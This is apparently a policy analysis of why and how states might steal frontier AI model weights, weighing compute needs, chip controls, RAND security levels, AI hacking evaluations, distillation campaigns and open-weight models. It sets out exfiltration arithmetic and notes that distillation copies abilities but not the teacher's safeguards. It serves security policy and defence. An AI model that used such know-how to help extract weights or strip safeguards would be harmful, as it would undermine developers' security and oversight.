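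Now suppose the state steals a model with 200 billion active weights, which needs 4 × 10¹¹ operations to generate each token. Utilisation is lower in inference, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and requests arrive unevenly. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumes 10%. At that rate, the 100,000 chips produce 25 million tokens a second, enough to run 500,000 copies of the model, or five per chip, at 50 tokens a second each.

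| | 100,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 165 days | 45 years |
| Output of the stolen model | 25 million tokens a second | 250,000 tokens a second |
| Copies at 50 tokens a second | 500,000 | 5,000 |

A state with 1,000 chips has no hope of training this model, but it could run thousands of copies of it.

The example leaves out memory, which matters a good deal. If the model has two trillion weights and stores each in one byte, a single set fills the memory of at least 23 H100s. Each copy also needs memory for the text it is working on, which the chip has to reread for every new token. Dean's worked example for a much larger future model allows about 25 gigabytes per copy. If the stolen model needed that much, memory bandwidth would limit 1,000 H100s to fewer than 3,000 copies at full speed. Copies working on short texts would need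 much less memory. Breakdowns, slow networks and chips scattered among many owners would reduce the number of copies further.

The training run and the stolen model also don't quite match. By the formula, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations on 200 billion active weights would use over 400 trillion tokens, more than ten times what Alibaba used for Qwen3. A model with a trillion active weights would use 83 trillion, which is more plausible, but the same chips could then run only a fifth as many copies.

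### What a thief avoids paying

The 165-day run uses about 397 million chip-hours. At the rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, the run would cost $600 million to $1.2 billion.

Training could easily take longer. xAI reportedly spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, as on the earlier stage of learning from text. The practice is inference, so utilisation is low, and Denain and Wu assume 5–20%. If half of the operations in the example ran at 10% utilisation, training would take about a year instead of 165 days.

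The experiments behind a model cost more than the final run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of its released models took 9.6% of that. The rest went to trial runs, generating training data and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs took 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, whose budgets were at least 20 times smaller. OpenAI also spent $1.8 billion on inference that year, according to Epoch AI, so final runs were about 7% of its total compute spending.

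At OpenAI's ratio, a developer that paid $600 million to $1.2 billion for a final run would have spent roughly $6–12 billion on research compute in all. Theft saves a follower the final run and the experiments it would still have needed. That is less than the whole amount, because a follower can skip many experiments by reading published papers, hearing rumours, training on a leading model's outputs, or learning that something is possible. The evidence on how much followers can skip is thin, since MiniMax's high share for final runs fits this explanation but Z.ai's share doesn't.

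The saving also depends on how much the thief wants to use the model. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that stolen weights become less attractive as developers get better results by letting models compute for longer on each task. The thief must also pay for that computation, which in large-scale use can cost far more than training did.

The example shows how large this effect is. If five copies share a chip, one copy working non-stop for a year uses about 1,750 chip-hours. The table compares that with the 397 million chip-hours for the final run. The last column shows the result if each copy needs 100 times as much computation, the increase Ord uses for illustration.

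| Copies running for a year | Share of computing cost that theft avoids | With 100 times the inference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.96% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 18% | 0.2% |

Stealing the weights saves a state nearly all the compute it would need to train a model and run a hundred copies of it. If the state wants a million copies, it still has to supply most of the total compute itself, and almost all of it in the case shown in the last column.

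### What the weights leave out

Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that the weights reveal a model's architecture but little about how the developer trained it. The thief doesn't get the training data, the record of failed experiments or the staff who know why one method worked and another didn't. Banerjee sees one possible exception. If the developer trained the model on internal documents, the thief might be able to extract trade secrets by asking the model for them.

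*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) treats weights and algorithmic secrets as separate targets. A large model's weights fill terabytes, while Dean supposes that the most important research insights from a month would fit in about ten kilobytes of text. A method that halves the cost of training would be worth billions of dollars to ByteDance or Alibaba. It would be worth almost nothing to North Korea, which has too few chips to use it but could use finished weights the same week it stole them.

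Stealing a model's weights also doesn't give a state the developer's later improvements, though the state can train the stolen model further, strip out its safeguards and use its answers as training data. It is unlikely to make money by selling access, either. Banerjee gives the example of Russia, which has too few chips to compete with OpenAI on price, and the original developer could respond by releasing a better model.

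A state that has stolen weights but few chips might do better to sell the weights to a state with more chips. Banerjee suggests that a buyer might pay $100 million or more, but doubts that the weights would be worth much while free models are only a few months behind. A state under sanctions might accept accelerators or fuel instead of money.

Chips rented abroad are less useful for stolen models than for lawful ones. About a third of the compute available to China at the end of 2025 was abroad. A company that loaded stolen American weights onto servers in Malaysia would put evidence of the theft where a foreign court could seize it. The compute a state can use for stolen models is therefore closer to what it has at home.

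### Capacity, advantage and time

A simple model of what the weights are worth to a thief is:

value = inference capacity × quality advantage × time until the advantage disappears

Inference capacity is the number of copies the state can run. The quality advantage is how much more a copy achieves than the best model the state could have used without stealing. The time is how long until the state can build, buy or download an equally good model.

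The last two factors are linked. Suppose a state is *g* months behind the frontier and its own models improve at the same pace as the leaders'. If it steals the newest model, its own models will match the stolen one after *g* months. The advantage starts out proportional to *g* and shrinks steadily to zero, so it averages half its initial size. The value is then proportional to capacity × *g*²/2. A state eight months behind gains four times as much from the same theft as one four months behind, because the advantage is twice as large and lasts twice as long.

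*g* is larger when the stolen model is unreleased. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a state four months behind the public frontier is seven months behind that model. Stealing it is then worth about three times as much as stealing a released model. Banerjee sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model if the model would greatly speed up AI research, and perhaps less if it would not.

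The stolen model may need more computing power than the alternative, Qwen3. Qwen3 has 22 billion active weights, about a ninth as many as the model in the example, so the same chips could run about nine times as many copies of it. For sorting documents or translating intercepted messages, nine copies of an adequate model might be more useful than one copy of an excellent model, in which case the theft would add little.

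### How chip controls change the value

Chip controls hold back the state's own models, which makes a stolen model a bigger improvement, but they also leave the state with fewer chips to run it on.

To see which effect is larger, suppose that a state would be four months behind even without controls. Suppose also that each halving of its compute sets its own models back by about another four months, which follows if effective compute at the frontier grows about 7.5-fold a year. If the controls leave it with a fraction *f* of the compute it would have had, the value of a stolen model is proportional to

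*f* × (4 + 6 ln(1/*f*))²

The table sets the value without controls at 1. "Broad use" means the state runs the model on all its chips. A "small operation" needs only a fixed number of copies, and in every row the state has enough chips to run them.

| Compute left by the controls | Months behind | Value for broad use | Value for a small operation | Broad use, if open models keep the gap to 8 months |
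|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 8 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 12 | 2.4 | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18 | 2.0 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 32 | 0.6 | 63 | 0.04 |

At first, tighter controls make theft more valuable even for broad use. The first halving of the state's compute halves the number of copies it can run but doubles the gap, which quadruples the value of each copy. By the time the state is 18 months behind, another halving multiplies the value of each copy by only about 1.5, too little to make up for losing half the copies. The value for broad use peaks when the state is about a year behind, with roughly a quarter of its compute left. For a small operation, the value keeps rising as controls tighten, because the lost chips don't matter.

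These numbers depend on rough assumptions, and open-weight models change the results most. Anyone can download a model that is perhaps three to eight months behind the frontier, so a state's own chip shortage cannot leave it further behind than that. If the gap is capped at eight months, the value of stolen weights for broad use falls steadily once the controls remove half the compute, while their value for a small operation levels off at about four times the starting figure.

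Russia, Iran and North Korea can already download Chinese models, regardless of what they can train themselves. Tighter controls on these states therefore mostly reduce their capacity to use stolen weights and give them little extra reason to steal. Controls on China have wider effects, because Chinese developers publish most of the best open-weight models. If the chip shortage slows those developers, the free models available to everyone will be worse, and theft will become somewhat more attractive to Russia and Iran as well as China.

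A limit on arithmetic speed alone widens the quality gap but does less to reduce a state's capacity to run stolen weights, because inference depends more on memory bandwidth. China's H20s, for example, would be much more useful for this than their H100e rating suggests. The January 2026 licensing policy is better designed in this respect because it set limits on both bandwidth and processing.

### From a hacking team to a national economy

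Cyber operations are the clearest case where a few copies are enough. By the example's arithmetic, a hundred copies need only 20 H100e. Three servers with eight H200s each could hold two trillion weights and leave about 14 gigabytes of working memory for each of the hundred copies. The servers would cost roughly $2.7 million at October 2026 grey-market prices, and no plausible chip control would stop a determined state from getting them.

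A state with a few important tasks might not need a stolen model, because it could let a free model work longer on each task. Ord cites evidence that using ten times as much inference on a task can improve results as much as using three to ten times as much compute in the initial training, until the gains level off.

The state could also make repeated attempts with a weaker model. On the scale that US government testers used for DeepSeek V4 Pro, that model succeeds about 7% of the time on a task where GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time. If the attempts were independent, at least one in ten tries with DeepSeek's model would succeed about half the time. That may be good enough for finding a flaw in software that the attacker can test at home, but it is a poor way to break into a guarded network, where the first failed attempt may alert the defenders. A stolen model is therefore worth most in operations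 where the attacker gets only one or two attempts.

Views differ on whether longer computation makes a stolen model more or less dangerous in the hands of a small group. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an essay from January 2025, argues that terrorists who stole an expensive model would struggle to pay for much output. Ord thinks misuse could become easier if the attacker needs only a few very good answers, such as on chemical or biological weapons. The disagreement is mostly about how much output the attacker needs. It hardly matters for a state, because even a poor government can run a few servers for months.

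Economy-wide use takes far more chips. If a country gave the model to 10 million office workers and a tenth of them were using it at any moment, it would need a million copies running, or 200,000 H100e. The central estimate of Russia's stock is about 11,000 H100e, which would support 55,000 copies. Stealing a better model would not ease this shortage, and might make it worse if the model were larger than the free one it replaced.

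Automated AI research is a less obvious case, because running the AI researchers takes few chips. Dean's best guess is that a leading American company in late 2027 will use only 6% of its compute to run AI researchers, with 35% going to their experiments, 22% to generating training data and 20% to training runs. His figure for experiments may be too low. He estimated that they took 4% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, while Denain and Wu's figures suggest a much larger share, though the two sources define the categories differently.

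By Dean's percentages, a laboratory with 100,000 chips would have 30,000 AI researchers and 35,000 chips for their experiments. A laboratory with 1,000 chips would have 300 researchers sharing 350 chips. A test run of one idea, using 10²⁴ operations at 35% utilisation, would take the larger laboratory about 23 hours and the smaller one three months. A state running stolen weights on so few chips could therefore test very few of its AI researchers' ideas. The researchers might still help it write better software or use its chips more efficiently, but they could not replace the missing experiments.

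Of the four states, only China has enough chips at home to benefit from stolen weights in all these uses. Even there, using the weights widely would take chips from companies that already have too few.

### How fast a stolen model loses value

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI concluded that new frontier capabilities were likely to be widely available in less than a year, on models small enough for a personal computer. In April 2026, forecasters at Sentinel, a group that tracks global risks, expected on average that an open-weight model would match Anthropic's Mythos by 15 December, about eight months later. Their 90% range ran from May 2026 to May 2028. They later gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would reach the level of Anthropic's Fable by March 2027, as measured by a fixed benchmark score.

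If a stolen model's advantage shrinks steadily to zero over eight months, three-quarters of its total value comes in the first four. A thief that takes two months to get the model working therefore loses 44% of that value. If the advantage lasts only four months, the thief loses 75% to the same delay.

Two months is a plausible guess for how long the thief would need to get the model running. The developer will have written its software for its own chips and data centres, while the thief may have a mixture of smuggled Nvidia servers and Huawei Ascends. Moving a very large model to Huawei's less mature software could take longer. A state with enough of the right chips and experienced engineers would get the model running sooner, so a chip shortage reduces how long the stolen model is useful as well as how many copies the state can run.

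A stolen model can lose its value even faster when it is used against an opponent. Suppose a state steals a model that is excellent at finding software flaws. The model may be eight months ahead of the state's own best, but the original developer still has it and will soon have a better one. If the developer uses it to find and fix the flaws first, the state's advantage could end within weeks. The state could keep spying for much longer on a neighbour with old software and few engineers.

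Selling or publishing the weights also ends the advantage quickly, so a state that wants to use them for operations has a strong reason to keep the theft secret.

### The theft in AI 2027

The forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading American company, a fictional firm called OpenBrain, is about six months ahead of China, which has roughly 12% of the world's AI compute. In early 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2, an unreleased model that can triple the pace of OpenBrain's research on algorithms.

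China's planners have to decide when to steal a model, because a theft will lead OpenBrain to tighten its security. Stealing an earlier model, Agent-1, would have sped up their research by nearly 50%, but they wait for Agent-2, which offers a much larger gain.

The stolen weights give China a substantial one-time gain, but chip supply then determines how fast each side moves. Chinese engineers get Agent-2 running and train it further, yet their project moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. OpenBrain has a better model within about a month. By August, China is two months behind instead of six. But OpenBrain's AI systems speed up its research 25-fold, while China's provide a tenfold speedup, so the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink.

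Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, have since revised their view of its timing several times. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the period in which AI takes over AI research would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of falling within 2027.

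In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They drew on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The forecasters calculated that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect an AI system that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

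If they are right, unreleased models are already becoming the kind of target the scenario describes. Faster progress would also make a stolen model fall behind its developer's newer models sooner. It might take longer to fall behind the thief's own models, since a state short of chips could not speed up its research as much.

The scenario is probably too generous in assuming that China merges its leading AI companies into a single national project in 2026 and gives that project most of its new chips. In December 2026, Chinese accelerators were still divided among many competing companies, universities and government bodies. A company that received stolen weights would have only its own share of the chips for experiments, unless Beijing took accelerators from the others.

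## How feasible is weight theft, and what can replace it?

A capable state that made it a priority could probably steal the weights of a leading model, though developers reveal too little about their defences for outsiders to estimate the odds. Most states can more easily download models that are only months behind the frontier, or train their own models on a leading model's answers.

### Five levels of security

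The usual yardstick is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024) that draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defines five security levels (SL), each meant to stop one class of attacker most of the time.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the protections RAND lists |
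|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who pick targets at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
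| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when serving users, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how badly a state wants the weights. SL4 should stop agencies that can run more than a hundred such operations a year, while SL5 is for the handful of operations that a leading state cares about most. A state that waited for one especially valuable model would probably make stealing it one of those top priorities. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 protections would stop anyone, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

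Unlike most secrets, model weights are so large that their size makes them harder to steal. A model with two trillion weights fills two terabytes at one byte each, while a server that generates 2,000 tokens a second sends out only about 8 kilobytes of text a second. If hardware capped the server's output at ten times that rate, a full copy of the weights would take more than nine months to get out. By then the thief could probably download an equally good model. The cap helps much less if thieves control many servers, or if the developer often sends the whole file to new data centres. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits cheap and very useful, while others considered them ineffective and disruptive.

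A cap of this kind does not protect research ideas. According to RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, these ideas are found in code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can reveal some of them in a brief conversation. A developer with excellent weight security could therefore still lose its training methods, which are most valuable to a rival with plenty of chips.

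### What outsiders know in 2026

According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, developers do not publicly state which security level they have reached, and some researchers still keep weights on their own machines, though this is becoming less common. A company that allowed this would fall short of SL2, RAND's second-lowest level, which requires developers to keep weights only on servers.

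Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of companies' defences would help attackers, but it leaves outsiders with only general assurances. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, and that it had scaled up testing of its safeguards and security controls. More testing is weak evidence of how well those controls would hold up against a state. Security specialists have drafted a first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which turns RAND's top security level into requirements for AI data centres. The standard gives developers a target, but it is not evidence that any of them has met it.

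RAND counted one clear case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of a leading model had leaked irreversibly. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, soon after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Both leaks came from people who already had permission to use the models, so they are evidence of the risk from partners and insiders, but little evidence of whether a foreign intelligence service could break in.

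Public records are a poor guide to whether a state has stolen model weights. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. A state that had stolen weights would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not know about the theft.

A country with few chips can still have plenty of hackers. RAND cites a defector's allegation, now more than ten years old, that North Korea spends 10–20% of its military budget on cyber operations, or roughly $400–800 million a year. If that is even roughly right, North Korea has an intelligence service that could attempt this kind of theft, despite having perhaps a few hundred H100e.

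### How AI's own hacking ability changes the odds

RAND assessed attackers before AI models could do much hacking themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these tests, a 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks.

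The test conditions favoured the attacker. Experts had built a chain of weaknesses into the network, and the attack started at the point where a hacker first gets in. According to AISI, the test networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. A developer at SL3 or above would have staff and software looking for intruders, so an attacker would also have to avoid detection. Taking over a network is also a different task from getting two terabytes out of it unnoticed. The tests therefore can't be used to estimate how likely AI is to succeed in stealing weights from a defended developer.

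Newer models have also become better at attacking real software and hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the company's hard challenges, up from 17% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite".

AI has probably changed who can attempt a serious attack more than what the best agencies can do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political activist, several criminals and a state spy who each ran campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic thinks such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If so, some groups that RAND put in the SL3 class can now attempt SL4 work, and a developer that has kept the same defences since 2024 is less secure than it was. The change is also speeding up. Help Net Security's *AI cyber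 capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the British institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November 2025 estimate.

A state could use an AI model to attempt the theft many times, though each failure would give defenders another chance to notice. Developers also get the strongest models first and can use them to look for weaknesses in their own security. A thief trying to steal an unreleased model would usually be attacking with a weaker one. That should help the defence if developers fix the weaknesses they find.

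### What American developers and officials allege about distillation

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. A company sends a strong "teacher" model many questions and trains its own "student" model on the answers. This is standard when a developer owns both models. American companies object when competitors do it without permission, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China.

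OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported such campaigns in February 2026. Uren's *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that Google cited 100,000 queries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges (a request and the model's reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

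Anthropic's September figures were larger still. The daily averages below are simple divisions.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

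Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot relayed nearly 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected.

US officials made similar accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in April. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation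 "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They thought the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying Beijing directed them. If they are right, distillation resembles chip smuggling, which the Chinese government also seems to tolerate more than organise.

On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had declined to confirm that Moonshot used distillation for Kimi K3 (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

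None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment on the advisory. Beijing's fullest reply, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026), came on 27 July, before Anthropic published its more detailed September account. The ministry said the accusations lacked any evidence and amounted to a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused of buying transcripts of conversations with Claude.

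Large-scale distillation almost certainly happened, since three competing American developers and several government agencies describe it, although the agencies may have relied partly on what the developers told them. The exact totals are less certain because they come from Anthropic's own logs and its judgement about who was behind each account, and Anthropic competes with the accused companies and lobbies for chip controls.

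### What distillation copies, and why it still takes chips

A student model learns best what appears often in its training data. Anthropic says distillation in its own research produced large gains in coding, tool use and logical reasoning, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. It also found that better reasoning carried over to subjects the exchanges hardly mentioned, including dangerous ones, but the teacher's safeguards did not.

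A distilled model's training data doesn't show how the teacher model handles questions that nobody asked it. The data also lacks most of the teacher's reasoning when the developer shows users only a summary, as Anthropic now does. Kratsios wrote that distilled models can't match the full abilities of the originals but sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on unpublished tests than on public ones, which fits this description, but tuning the model to public tests could also explain the gap.

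Distillation also works only on models the company can query. Anthropic says it has seen no attempt to distil its Mythos models, which the public can't use. Yet Ruberry reports that Anthropic warned in September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. If both statements are right, Z.ai reached that level through its own work, by distilling other models, or both. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up on copying cyber skills from Claude Fable because of the model's safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model. Protecting one model from distillation achieves little while others of similar quality are easier to query.

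Training on the answers takes few chips. If Alibaba kept all 151 million exchanges and each contained 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, they would total about 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Alibaba used to train Qwen3. Training a model with 22 billion active weights, as Qwen3 has, on those tokens would take about 4 × 10²² operations. A hundred H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed could do that in about six days in 8-bit arithmetic, or about twelve in 16-bit.

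But the student has to be a competent model already, and training Qwen3 took about 120 times as many operations. A serious developer also needs chips to test which answers help, to let the student practise, and to serve its users. Anthropic therefore argues that large-scale distillation depends on advanced chips, so chip controls limit it too. This argument is convincing for Alibaba or Moonshot, which build their own models from scratch. In July the US government accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips as well as distilling Claude, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). The argument is weaker for a state that downloads a finished model and improves it, because somebody else has already done the training that takes the most computation.

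### Open-weight models

Downloading an open-weight model is legal in most cases, takes hours and needs no chips beyond those that run it. The developer also can't monitor what the user does with it. Open models generally trail the best closed models by about three to eight months. In 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

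These models also spread the results of distillation. If the American accusations are right, a Russian bank that downloads Kimi gets some of what Moonshot copied from Claude, without opening any fraudulent accounts itself.

The weakness of relying on open models is that their developers could stop publishing them. Moonshot or Alibaba could sell access instead, and Beijing could decide that the best models are too valuable to give away. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the US government would examine Chinese open models for stolen intellectual property and might impose sanctions. Sanctions could discourage future releases, but people would still have the weights they had already downloaded.

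### Which option would a state choose?

The table ranks the four options for a state that is short of chips, with 1 as the best.

| Option | Compute needed to get the model | Quality | Delay | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | 1 (none) | 3 (months behind) | 1 (days) | 1 (nothing to hide) |
| Theft | 1 (none) | 1 (can include unreleased models) | 3 (break-in, then perhaps two months of setup) | 3 (often stays secret) |
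| Distillation | 3 (about a hundred chips, or thousands without a downloaded model) | 2 (usually below the teacher) | 2 (weeks to months) | 4 (the developer handles every request) |
| Training alone | 4 (thousands of chips or more) | 4 (limited by the shortage) | 4 (months to years) | 2 (only the chip purchases) |

Theft carries less risk of exposure than distillation, because the victim of distillation has a log of every exchange. But getting caught would probably have worse consequences for theft. Companies accused of distillation have so far faced blocked accounts, public accusations and threats of sanctions, while a proven state theft of a frontier model could bring much harsher retaliation.

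A state with about 1,000 H100e or fewer, such as North Korea and probably Iran, would use open-weight models for nearly everything. It might still steal a model for its hackers, who need to run only a few copies and may get just one chance at a well-guarded target. Such a state is already under heavy sanctions, so it has little to lose if the theft becomes public.

A state with around 10,000 chips, such as Russia, would probably start from an open model, train it further on local data and distil from whatever American models it could reach. It could use a stolen model more widely than North Korea could, but not widely enough to change its economy. It would be tempted to steal one mainly for intelligence and military work.

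China has around two million H100e at home, so it can train its own models, and its companies appear to combine this with distillation. They have little reason to steal a released model that they can query for a modest price. China has more reason to steal an unreleased model, because its companies can't distil it and the country has enough chips to use it widely. But Chinese companies have more to lose than Russian ones, including foreign customers and rented data centres, so if China attempted such a theft, an intelligence service would be more likely than a company to carry it out.

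### Do chip controls encourage theft?

Anthropic treats chip controls and protection against copying as parts of the same policy, each covering a gap left by the other. A rival that can't get chips is less able to train models, to distil on a large scale or to run models it steals.

The opposing argument is that a company or state that can't buy enough chips will look for another way to keep up. A small hacking unit has more incentive to steal model weights as the shortage grows, though open-weight models limit this effect by giving every state a fairly good alternative.

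The record of distillation doesn't settle whether chip controls drive companies to copy rivals' models. US agencies date DeepSeek's campaigns to late 2024, two years after the first chip controls but also just after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which gave competitors something new to copy. And if the Chinese ministry is right that American companies distil Chinese models, companies do this even when they can buy all the chips they can afford. The Soviet Union likewise collected vast numbers of unclassified documents that no embargo covered. Chip controls probably add to a motive that would exist without them.

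Both arguments are reasons to spend more on weight security. If controls push rivals towards theft, better security is the obvious remedy, and if they don't, it still protects what the controls are meant to preserve. The disagreement is about whether to sell more chips in the hope of reducing theft. Selling more chips to China looks like a bad trade for Washington, since they would help Chinese developers train, distil and run any models, including any they stole.

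The two policies do conflict over punishment. Just Security published a proposal to answer distillation with escalating penalties, including placement on the Entity List, because developers' technical defences have not been enough. The threat of losing access to American chips can deter only a company that still has some access. DeepSeek and Moonshot might hesitate if they expected licensed H200s next year. A company that expects none, or already gets its best chips from smugglers, has much less reason to hold back.
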